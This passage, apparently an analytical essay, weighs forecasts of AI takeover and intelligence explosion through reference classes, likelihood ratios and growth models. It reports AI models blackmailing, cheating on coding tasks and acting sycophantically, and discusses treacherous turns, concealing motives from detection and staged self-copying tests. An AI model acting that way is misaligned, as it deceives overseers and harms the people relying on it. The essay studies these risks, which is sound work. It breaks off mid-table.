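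Hanson's reference class is the great accelerations in economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. Once farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution the economy has doubled about every 15 years. The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, and by 2008 the industrial era had already had ten. If the eras are alike, another acceleration is overdue, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. Hanson thinks machines that match people at most kinds of mental work could cause this, so his forecast doesn't need a superintelligence.

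Hanson defends the comparison by pointing out that any useful way of thinking about an object ignores most of its features. We consider a hammer's weight and size when deciding whether to carry it in a tool kit, and whether it conducts electricity when deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. He thinks the economics of growth picks out the right features of AI, because thousands of researchers have tested its concepts on data for decades. He distrusts concepts invented specifically for a distant future, where nobody can check them.

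Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class almost assumes the conclusion. He sees self-improving AI as a new kind of event, most comparable to the first molecules that copied themselves and the emergence of human intelligence, each of which introduced a new way of producing complex designs. He notes that a mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread to every member of a population of 100,000 animals, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of parts in a day. Nobody could have predicted the speed of human design by extrapolating from the speed of evolution.

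Even when they discussed the same event, they looked at different features of it. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He thinks farming mattered because it led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing.

Yudkowsky also argues that past cases are a good guide only if the new case is about as similar to them as they are to each other. This year's Christmas shopping will probably take as long as last year's. But the rate at which computer chips improved depended on engineers who thought at human speed, so we shouldn't expect the same rate if the engineers think a million times faster. When everyone picks a different "obvious" reference class, he takes this as a sign that the new case is too different from the old ones.

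This is a good objection to Hanson's precise forecast of how fast the economy will double, and Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern wouldn't continue at 25% to 50%. But Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't give a probability. He says his method supports only loose conclusions, for example that research should speed up when researchers think faster. We can't infer from that when an AI will start to improve itself, or why the chance of a sudden takeover should be 10% rather than 1%.

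### How the choice changes the prior

Suppose we want the prior probability that the economy will switch to a much faster rate of growth in the next fifty years. Hanson's history contains two such switches, to farming and to industry, in two million years. Those years contain 40,000 fifty-year periods, so the prior is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005%. If we start with the first farms, about 10,000 years ago, there are 200 periods and one later switch, so the prior is 0.5%. If we count doublings instead of years, there are two switches in 26 doublings, or one in thirteen. The economy doubles about 3.3 times in fifty years at its present rate, so the chance of at least one switch is 1 − (12/13)^3.3, or about 23%.

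Suppose someone finds evidence that is twenty times as likely if a switch is coming as if it isn't. A prior of 0.005% rises to 0.1%, a prior of 0.5% to about 9%, and a prior of 23% to about 86%. So people who agree about Hanson's history and the new evidence can still disagree about whether a switch is nearly impossible or very likely.

A forecaster needs a causal reason for choosing one of these counts. Hanson argues that most innovations come from people who build and use things, so a larger economy tries out more ideas. If he is right, the chance of a great innovation depends more on how much people are doing than on how many years pass. We could then infer little about the next fifty years from a thousand years in which a few thousand people hunted, so it would be better to count doublings than years. The claim that every doubling has the same chance of a switch is much less secure, because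 it rests on only two switches.

A reference class should also predict cases that the forecaster didn't use to choose it. Someone who knew only that the hunting era had lasted nine doublings might have guessed nine for farming. The actual number was seven, so the guess would have been close, but that is only one success. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests also checking whether growth was fairly smooth throughout the hunting era, as his model implies, though he says the data from that time are poor.

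Some reference classes fail because their members don't share relevant causes. Yudkowsky mentions someone who put the arrival of superintelligence in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which has had a success rate of 0%. Those failures are a reason to distrust people who are excited about the future, but prophecies and engineering projects fail for different reasons. If several classes still seem reasonable, a forecaster can average them. Equal weights on 0.005% and 23% give about 11.5%. Almost all of that comes from the 23%, which is based on counting in doublings, so the choice to count that way most needs justification.

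## What observations would count for or against

People who start from different priors can still agree eventually if they accept the same observations as evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize and write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

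In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if companies keep using training methods like today's, they will produce AI with preferences very different from ours, and that once this AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But a theory about what training does to an AI should also have consequences for the AI that companies train now. If it applies only to future superintelligence, and fits whatever today's systems do, nobody can test it.

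Their essay complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present no evidence, make no predictions in advance, and give no reason to expect a sharp line between a time when engineers can still correct an AI and a time when they can't.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival theory is true. We update by multiplying the odds we gave the first theory by this ratio. Suppose we think the two theories are equally likely. If an observation has a probability of 90% under the first and 95% under the rival, the ratio is about 0.95, and our credence in the first theory should fall from 50% to about 49%. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3, and our credence should rise to 75%. So a theory can be testable without ruling anything out completely, as long as some observations are much more or much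 less probable under it than under its rival.

Suppose the rival to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that training usually gives an AI the motives its makers intended. A chatbot that politely offers to help is then hardly evidence either way, because companies train chatbots until they do this. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" and an AI's claim to be friendly "just not very much evidence about its internal state". If good behaviour has a probability of 90% under their theory and 95% under the rival, then bad behaviour has probabilities of 10% and 5%. Someone who starts with 50% credence in each theory should lower their credence in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to 49% after seeing good behaviour, but raise it to 67% after seeing bad behaviour.

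Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour of this kind in an online appendix to the book. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. It is legitimate to treat such cases as considerable support for the theory and good behaviour as almost irrelevant, but good behaviour can't be completely irrelevant if bad behaviour counts in the theory's favour. For example, if good behaviour is 90% likely when the theory is true and 95% likely when it is false, twenty independent observations of it would lower a 50% credence in the theory to about 25%.

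Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is better evidence than twenty conversations with one chatbot, which aren't independent because they all result from the same training.

How much an observation supports a theory also depends on which rival theory it is compared with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory of "alien drives" with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, and the cases in the appendix fit theirs better. Barnett and colleagues compare it with a theory of human drives. They find all the behaviour listed there distinctly human, including Grok's playing MechaHitler, since Hitler was a person. In a LessWrong reply to their essay, S.K. mentions behaviour that is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o developed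 a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also notes that Grok had only been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing MechaHitler.

Human drives might not be much safer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that a superintelligent human would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person would have preferences the rest of us don't share.

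### Missing evidence and a low prior

Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why they expect AI to have the wrong motives contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. Barnett and colleagues find "effectively zero empirical research" in the chapter.

"That is improbable" and "you haven't proved it" are different objections, because missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to have that evidence if the claim were true. Before 1610, nobody had good evidence that Jupiter had moons. This was a reason not to be confident that it had any, but not a reason to think it had none, since people without telescopes would hardly have noticed them. Once astronomers had good telescopes, their failure to find a moon around Venus was strong evidence that Venus has none.

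Another commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay said there are good reasons to think the relevant behaviour won't appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers produce it in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. If this is right, we can learn little from the lack of evidence today. But people with a low prior also have no reason to raise it, so the case has to rest on the theoretical argument. Someone who finds no good evidence in a whole book by leading advocates can reasonably become a little more sceptical, because the advocates would presumably have included such evidence if they had it.

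The theoretical argument relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be equally hard to predict what an AI will want after training. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little of what is in a brain and nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people have extramarital sex even in cultures that condemn it.

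Adjusting an AI directly should give a company more control than evolution had, but an AI with different motives could still have behaved the same way throughout training. Researchers could test which comparison is better by training many small networks for different purposes and checking how often they can predict what each will do in an unfamiliar situation. This would provide evidence about this part of the theory before anyone builds a superintelligence.

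Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say she might be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. They are right about the coworker, because we know a lot about coworkers and very few of them are poisoners. We have no similar experience of AI that is more capable than people, so the example shows how a low prior works but not that hostile AI deserves one.

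### Predictions made in advance

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies could make them act friendly. They also say that whenever evidence seemed to count against the pair's theories, the two argued that the theories had always been compatible with it. Another review of the book, *jdp reviews IABIED*, similarly calls some of Yudkowsky's arguments "almost unfalsifiable". This complaint is harder to answer, because anyone can choose probabilities of 90% and 95% after seeing the result.

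*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, would kill everyone. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (lc, 2026) checks them against four years of progress. lc still agrees with most of the list but found few testable predictions in it. Much of the argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", and Yudkowsky doesn't say how powerful or how far. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more specific in a reply to Yudkowsky a week later. lc thinks he was right that developers would train AI on many short tasks and that AI would first advance science by working closely with people.

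One of Yudkowsky's more definite claims is that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the best methods for the problems we want solved also solve problems we don't. lc thinks this was wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and the models then improve at those skills much faster than at others. A commenter replied that when companies train models to be good software engineers, the models become good lawyers too. Both may be right, so the disagreement depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other skills, which lc expects the companies have measured.

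Yudkowsky has made some predictions that people can check. In 2021 he gave more than a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Longterm Wiki marks Yudkowsky's prediction correct. The likelihood ratio is at least 2, so someone who had considered their views of AI progress equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of at least 67%, on this evidence alone. But the result is evidence about the pace of progress in mathematics, and provides very little about AI's goals.

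In September 2022, Yudkowsky traded in a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His trades lowered the market's probability to 25%. A commenter on lc's post pointed out that Yudkowsky might have expected the research to fail or thought there were no such patterns to find, so even a bet with a deadline may not test the theory behind it.

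Yudkowsky has avoided giving dates for the arrival of AGI. Randall reports in a comment that Yudkowsky has said he considers "naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Yudkowsky argues that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This is reasonable in principle. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing its moves, but they had its earlier results to go on. According to lc, some people who disagree with Yudkowsky predicted AI's path quite well and used those predictions in arguing against him.

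Several commenters thought this was unfair. One said that Christiano was only slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, and that Christiano now gave just a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another commenter had understood MIRI to be predicting an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and said that relying on this would have led to bad predictions. MIRI's defenders now say that this was only a scenario MIRI hadn't ruled out. A third commenter supported them by citing a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky didn't commit to any speed and stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case. If the defenders are right, gradual progress doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but a sudden jump wouldn't have given him much support either.

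Forecasters can avoid these arguments by stating beforehand what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

### The "one try" claim

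Yudkowsky and Soares write that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, an AI that tries to kill everyone will succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, "on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues reply that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by building successive versions and fixing whatever went wrong. They expect the same method to work for AI unless it goes instantly from helpless to overwhelmingly powerful. Microsoft, for example, is between those extremes, because it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They think AI will also pass through this middle range, where people can correct problems. They say OpenAI made its models much more controllable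 in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the possibility of slow progress by imagining people who try to enslave young dragons. They argue that slow growth makes little difference, because the adult dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer.

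They are right about dragons, but the argument doesn't depend on dragons. A commenter on lc's post imagined an AI whose capability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, and which is harmless until it passes zero. Every test is reassuring for fifty months, and then the AI becomes dangerous without any jump in capability. S.K.'s reason to expect this pattern is that no present AI could survive without people or take over the world, so even one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying.

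The "one try" claim therefore requires Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a dangerous AI behaves well until it can win, but not a sudden increase in capability. A bank can't test whether a clerk would steal £50 million if she were sure to get away with it, but it can see whether she takes £100 left in an unwatched drawer, and later £10,000.

Researchers can do something similar by giving an AI a staged chance to copy itself to an outside computer. Suppose an AI with harmful aims has a 70% chance of attempting this at least once in a long series of trials, and an AI without such aims has a 5% chance. An attempt would raise a 50% credence that the AI has harmful aims to 93%, and no attempt would lower it to 24%. Either result is far stronger evidence than a polite conversation. However, the AI must not realise the opportunity is staged. A commenter on lc's post warned that Anthropic's methods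 for finding hidden bad motives rely substantially on its models being unable to conceal them, and that this is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

lc points out that engineers don't have to make methods designed for GPT-3 work on a much later model. They only have to deal with the difference between each model and the next. This helps if an AI's behaviour changes gradually as it becomes more capable, but much less if it changes only when the AI can win.

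Studying each model also takes time. MIRI argues that people can quickly redesign digital systems even after releasing them, and that AI could improve itself much faster than people can improve themselves. If so, AI may pass through the middle region too quickly for people to learn much from the models in it. Whether it will is a question about arrival, and we can't use the dragon example to answer it.

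### Kruel's tests

Sceptics can also be vague about what would change their minds, or choose the wrong test. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, three prominent AI researchers wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue passed that test in 1997 by examining huge numbers of positions, but we learned little about human thought from it.

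Kruel was unusually willing to name tests. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), he asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. In his 2013 exchange with the former MIRI employee, he asked for evidence such as a machine that could quickly learn Go without human help and beat the best players.

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned Go by playing itself millions of times. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind's Go-Playing AI Doesn't Need Human Help To Beat Us Anymore*, after three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In December DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules and within a day was playing better than the chess program Stockfish.

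Kruel's other tests have had mixed results. He wanted a robot that could find its way around the real world and survive threats and attacks about as well as *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Driverless taxis partly pass this test at best. They now carry passengers through several cities, but they depend on people for power and repairs, and crowds have set fire to some of them. Kruel also asked how maximising expected utility would work in practice. The former employee replied that it was already a standard AI technique, which is true but doesn't show that it would work for a general agent in the real world.

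Nobody has proved the theorem he wanted, that a simple algorithm that is practical to run could probably improve itself explosively. Nor has anyone proved that extra computing power wouldn't bring strongly diminishing returns. A commenter on his 2011 essay suggested that mathematics might instead count against explosive improvement. Designing circuits involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every large case, and if none exists, improvements in hardware might soon become much harder to find. But the commenter added that the cases designers meet may be easier than the worst ones.

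Kruel's last demand was for conclusive evidence that current research would lead to superhuman AI with a drive to ignore any limits on its resources or the scope of its task. Nobody has that either, but conclusive evidence is a far higher standard than the one he set with Go.

### How much the passed tests should change

In the 2011 essay, Kruel doubted that the evidence justified giving an intelligence explosion a probability above 1%. Suppose he started at 1%, and a program that taught itself Go was three times as likely to appear if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't. Seeing such a program should then have raised his estimate to about 3%.

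The ratio may be lower than three. Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, predicted that an AI with simple values might solve some well-defined, narrow problems but would lack the creativity to match the range of research of a human society. Go is such a problem, so AlphaGo Zero fits that prediction. If Kruel expected such programs all along, their success isn't much evidence against him, but then it was a poor test to ask for. Barnett and colleagues find the same fault in Yudkowsky and Soares.

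The 2012 essay also divides the case for an explosion into five premises: rapid self-improvement is logically possible, it is physically possible, it is economically feasible, it is the default result of creating AGI, and people will develop AGI quickly. If each premise has a probability of 50% given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. If a test raised one of those probabilities to 90% and left the others unchanged, the chance would rise to only about 6%.

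Some of Kruel's expectations have turned out badly. He thought an AI couldn't conceal a plan for world domination from its creators, because they could inspect its algorithms. Engineers can inspect every number in a modern neural network, but they understand only a little of what the numbers do. He also expected progress to come from slowly improving expert systems, but companies made language models by training large networks on text. He did better in expecting gradual development. In spring 2026, lc wrote that there had not yet been a sharp jump in capability, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research.

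If a group of experts repeatedly underestimates how well new models will score on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, that is a good reason to give less weight to their predictions that AI will soon stop improving on these tests. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because scores would also rise quickly if people were still doing the research and companies were spending more on it.

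AlphaGo Zero shows the difference between capability and an intelligence explosion. It became far better than any person at Go without human examples, so a program can surpass people at a difficult intellectual task without human teachers. But DeepMind's engineers wrote its learning method, and the program never improved that method. It could also play millions of games quickly, and the rules determined who had won each one. An AI that tries to design a better AI may have to wait weeks for the result of a single experiment, and the result may be unclear.

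A better test for an intelligence explosion would be whether AI companies make equally large improvements in less and less time while their human staff and computing power stay the same. If this has an 80% chance of happening when an explosion has begun and a 10% chance when it hasn't, seeing it would raise a 50% credence in an explosion to about 89%. On the same assumptions, the credence would instead fall from 50% to about 18% if AI took over most of the research and progress still didn't speed up.

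## Whether self-improvement would accelerate

AI companies buy more chips and hire more researchers every year, so nobody has seen how fast AI would improve if both stayed fixed. Anyone who predicts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate has to estimate how much each improvement would help with the next one. The earliest authors relied on examples and analogies. Economists now use an equation in which a single number, *r*, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and several groups have tried to measure *r*.

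### One observation about Turing

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers bases his case for an intelligence explosion on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad quotes him as saying that, if anything, a 10% increase in intelligence would lead to so many breakthroughs that the next increase would be significantly larger than 10%.

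If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the hundredth successor is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10% to 9% to 8.1%, no successor becomes 2.7 times as intelligent as the original. The two series are hard to tell apart at first. After three generations, the machines are 33% more intelligent than the original in the first case and 30% in the second.

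Chalmers's evidence is the contrast between Turing and the average person as designers. Thorstad doubts that the difference in their abilities was small, and objects that the contrast is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that the proportionality thesis held in Turing's day and still expect the gains to shrink later. Thorstad is right that one observation can't distinguish the two series. The thesis also concerns generations of machines rather than years, so it leads to an explosion only if the generations follow each other quickly enough.

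### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose a system of intelligence *I* does all its own design work, and its optimization power is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, which may be long. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so each doubling of intelligence makes the next unit half as hard to gain. The rate of growth is then proportional to *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year,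 intelligence becomes infinite after two years.

The ratio is close to a definition, so the argument depends on Bostrom's reasons for thinking that recalcitrance will be low. Thorstad examines five of them, three of which describe ordinary improvements. Engineers could simplify a computer copy of a human brain or copy other people's brains, train a system on the whole Library of Congress instead of a small database, or run a system on more hardware. Thorstad agrees that these improvements may well happen, but sees no reason why they should lead to an explosion. Bostrom himself concedes that improvements to brain copies may soon reach diminishing returns, and humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress.

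The other two reasons are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, and that AI might start improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these add little to the hypothesis that Bostrom is trying to support. This is clearly true of the idea about self-improvement. The single insight is a more specific possibility, but Thorstad says Bostrom offers no evidence that such an insight exists.

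Bostrom gives one argument from data. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people apply roughly constant effort to it, which he says is about what Moore's law and better software have achieved. Under those conditions, recalcitrance would have fallen as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose about eighteenfold. Recalcitrance therefore didn't fall the way Bostrom's model requires, even if we count transistors as intelligence.

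### Hominids and uranium

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the problem. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number would be for an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He says he isn't arguing that the AI would behave like uranium.

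He describes three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, the AI's efforts fizzle out. The argument for this case is that most computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might accomplish only a little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, as other inventions have. If *k* is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, an intelligence explosion follows.

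Yudkowsky's evidence for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection didn't need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in intelligence. People then invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its inventions to make equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects it to improve much faster than people have.

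The hominid record is reasonable evidence against the view that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to increase. But the record ends with *Homo sapiens*, so it doesn't show how hard the next steps are. There is also no agreed scale for comparing the gain from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the gain from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also discusses whether our sample is biased, because nobody would be here to study a lineage in which intelligence had stopped increasing too early.

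### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same result needs half as much computing power. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. A standard model of innovation, which economists owe to Charles Jones, gives the speed of improvement as

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage falls.

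Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of processors stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *C* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *C* is another constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. This is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

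Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.5, then β is 2/3, and each doubling takes about 79% (2^(−1/3)) as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 135% as long.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
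| Tenth doubling | 14.5 years | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If *r* is 1.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so it must stop holding before then.

*r* determines whether growth accelerates, and λ − β determines how sharply. If *r* is 1.5 but λ is only 0.5, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, instead of 79%. *r* also differs from Yudkowsky's *k*, since a reactor with *k* slightly above 1 doubles its neutrons at regular intervals, while software with *r* slightly above 1 doubles at shorter and shorter intervals.

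Researchers can estimate *r* from past data, unlike recalcitrance. *r* is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *A* and *R* both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*. For example, if research effort doubles every year and software efficiency doubles every eight months, *r* is 1.5.

The equation also shows that we can conclude little from hominid evolution. Suppose that selection pressure was constant. If intelligence grew by equal amounts in equal times, then β is 1 and, with λ at 1, *r* is 1. If it grew by equal percentages in equal times, β is 0 and *r* is infinite. Without a scale for measuring intelligence, we can't tell which happened.

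The model simplifies by assuming that AI can do every part of the research, that a better method takes effect immediately, and that λ and β stay constant however far the software has come. It includes computing power only for running AI researchers, although they would also need it for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds computing power for research as a separate input, which could hold progress back if extra labour can't replace it. *A* measures how efficiently software achieves a result, which isn't the same as how intelligent it is.

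### How much harder ideas get

Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won more than forty approvals for every billion dollars they spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they won fewer than one. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain and not from who is working on them. He argues that even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

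But if AI does the research, the number of researchers also grows in each round. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but growth can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. Thorstad's own figures for computer chips illustrate this. If chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, which makes *r* about 5. Each doubling of capacity was roughly 15% harder than the last, which is far too small an increase to bring *r* below 1.

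This doesn't mean that chips could have improved themselves explosively, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of people who can design chips. Thorstad's point about intelligence and hardware is therefore a stronger objection than his point about ideas. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains in performance.

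However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale for chess, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.6-fold a year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. So even on this measure, performance has grown more slowly than computing power, although the software was improving too.

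An explosion depends on how much research effort grows when software improves. Let *q* be the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. The simple model sets *q* at 1. If *q* can take other values, *R* is proportional to *A*^*q*, and growth accelerates only when *q* × *r* is greater than 1. If a doubling of efficiency increased research effort by only 41%, *q* would be 0.5, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

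### "Rebooting the Singularity"

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They divide the hypothesis into a strong version and a weak one. Both predict a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but the weak version needs weaker assumptions about growth. They argue that the weak version has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections, yet is almost as worrying for safety.

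A weak version can be true even if *r* is below 1. Suppose a company's software has been doubling in efficiency every 12 months, and AI then takes over the research and raises research effort tenfold overnight. With λ at 1, the next doubling takes only 1.2 months. If *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes 135% as long as the one before, so progress slows, and the ninth doubling takes about 13 months. But the software still doubles five times in the first year, which would have taken five years at the old rate.

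This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns make the danger remote, since a government might find it very hard to deal with five years of progress in one. It is also less extraordinary than the claim Thorstad attacks, so it needs less evidence. But a 32-fold gain in efficiency may fall far short of a superintelligence. Thorstad disputes that growth will continue far beyond the human level, and a burst that fades after a year or two doesn't show that it will.

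For the strong version, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson present evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. In their model, the number of AI researchers is by default proportional to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. One critic objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers, who bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked the critic to imagine a machine that duplicates a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems. They would also all be as talented as Ava, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people.

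The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would be about as useful as Kirk-Giannini supposed, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. But the strong version depends on the case with a very large number of copies, where the critic's objection is most serious.

### Estimates of *r*

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods for estimating the returns to research and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. One difficulty is that nobody records research effort directly, so researchers use substitutes such as staff numbers or spending. (Erdil and Besiroglu are also two of the founders of Mechanize who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares.)

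Tadepalli (2026), an economist at GovAI, gives the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff. He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists earlier estimates, all from 2025, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

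| Researchers | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
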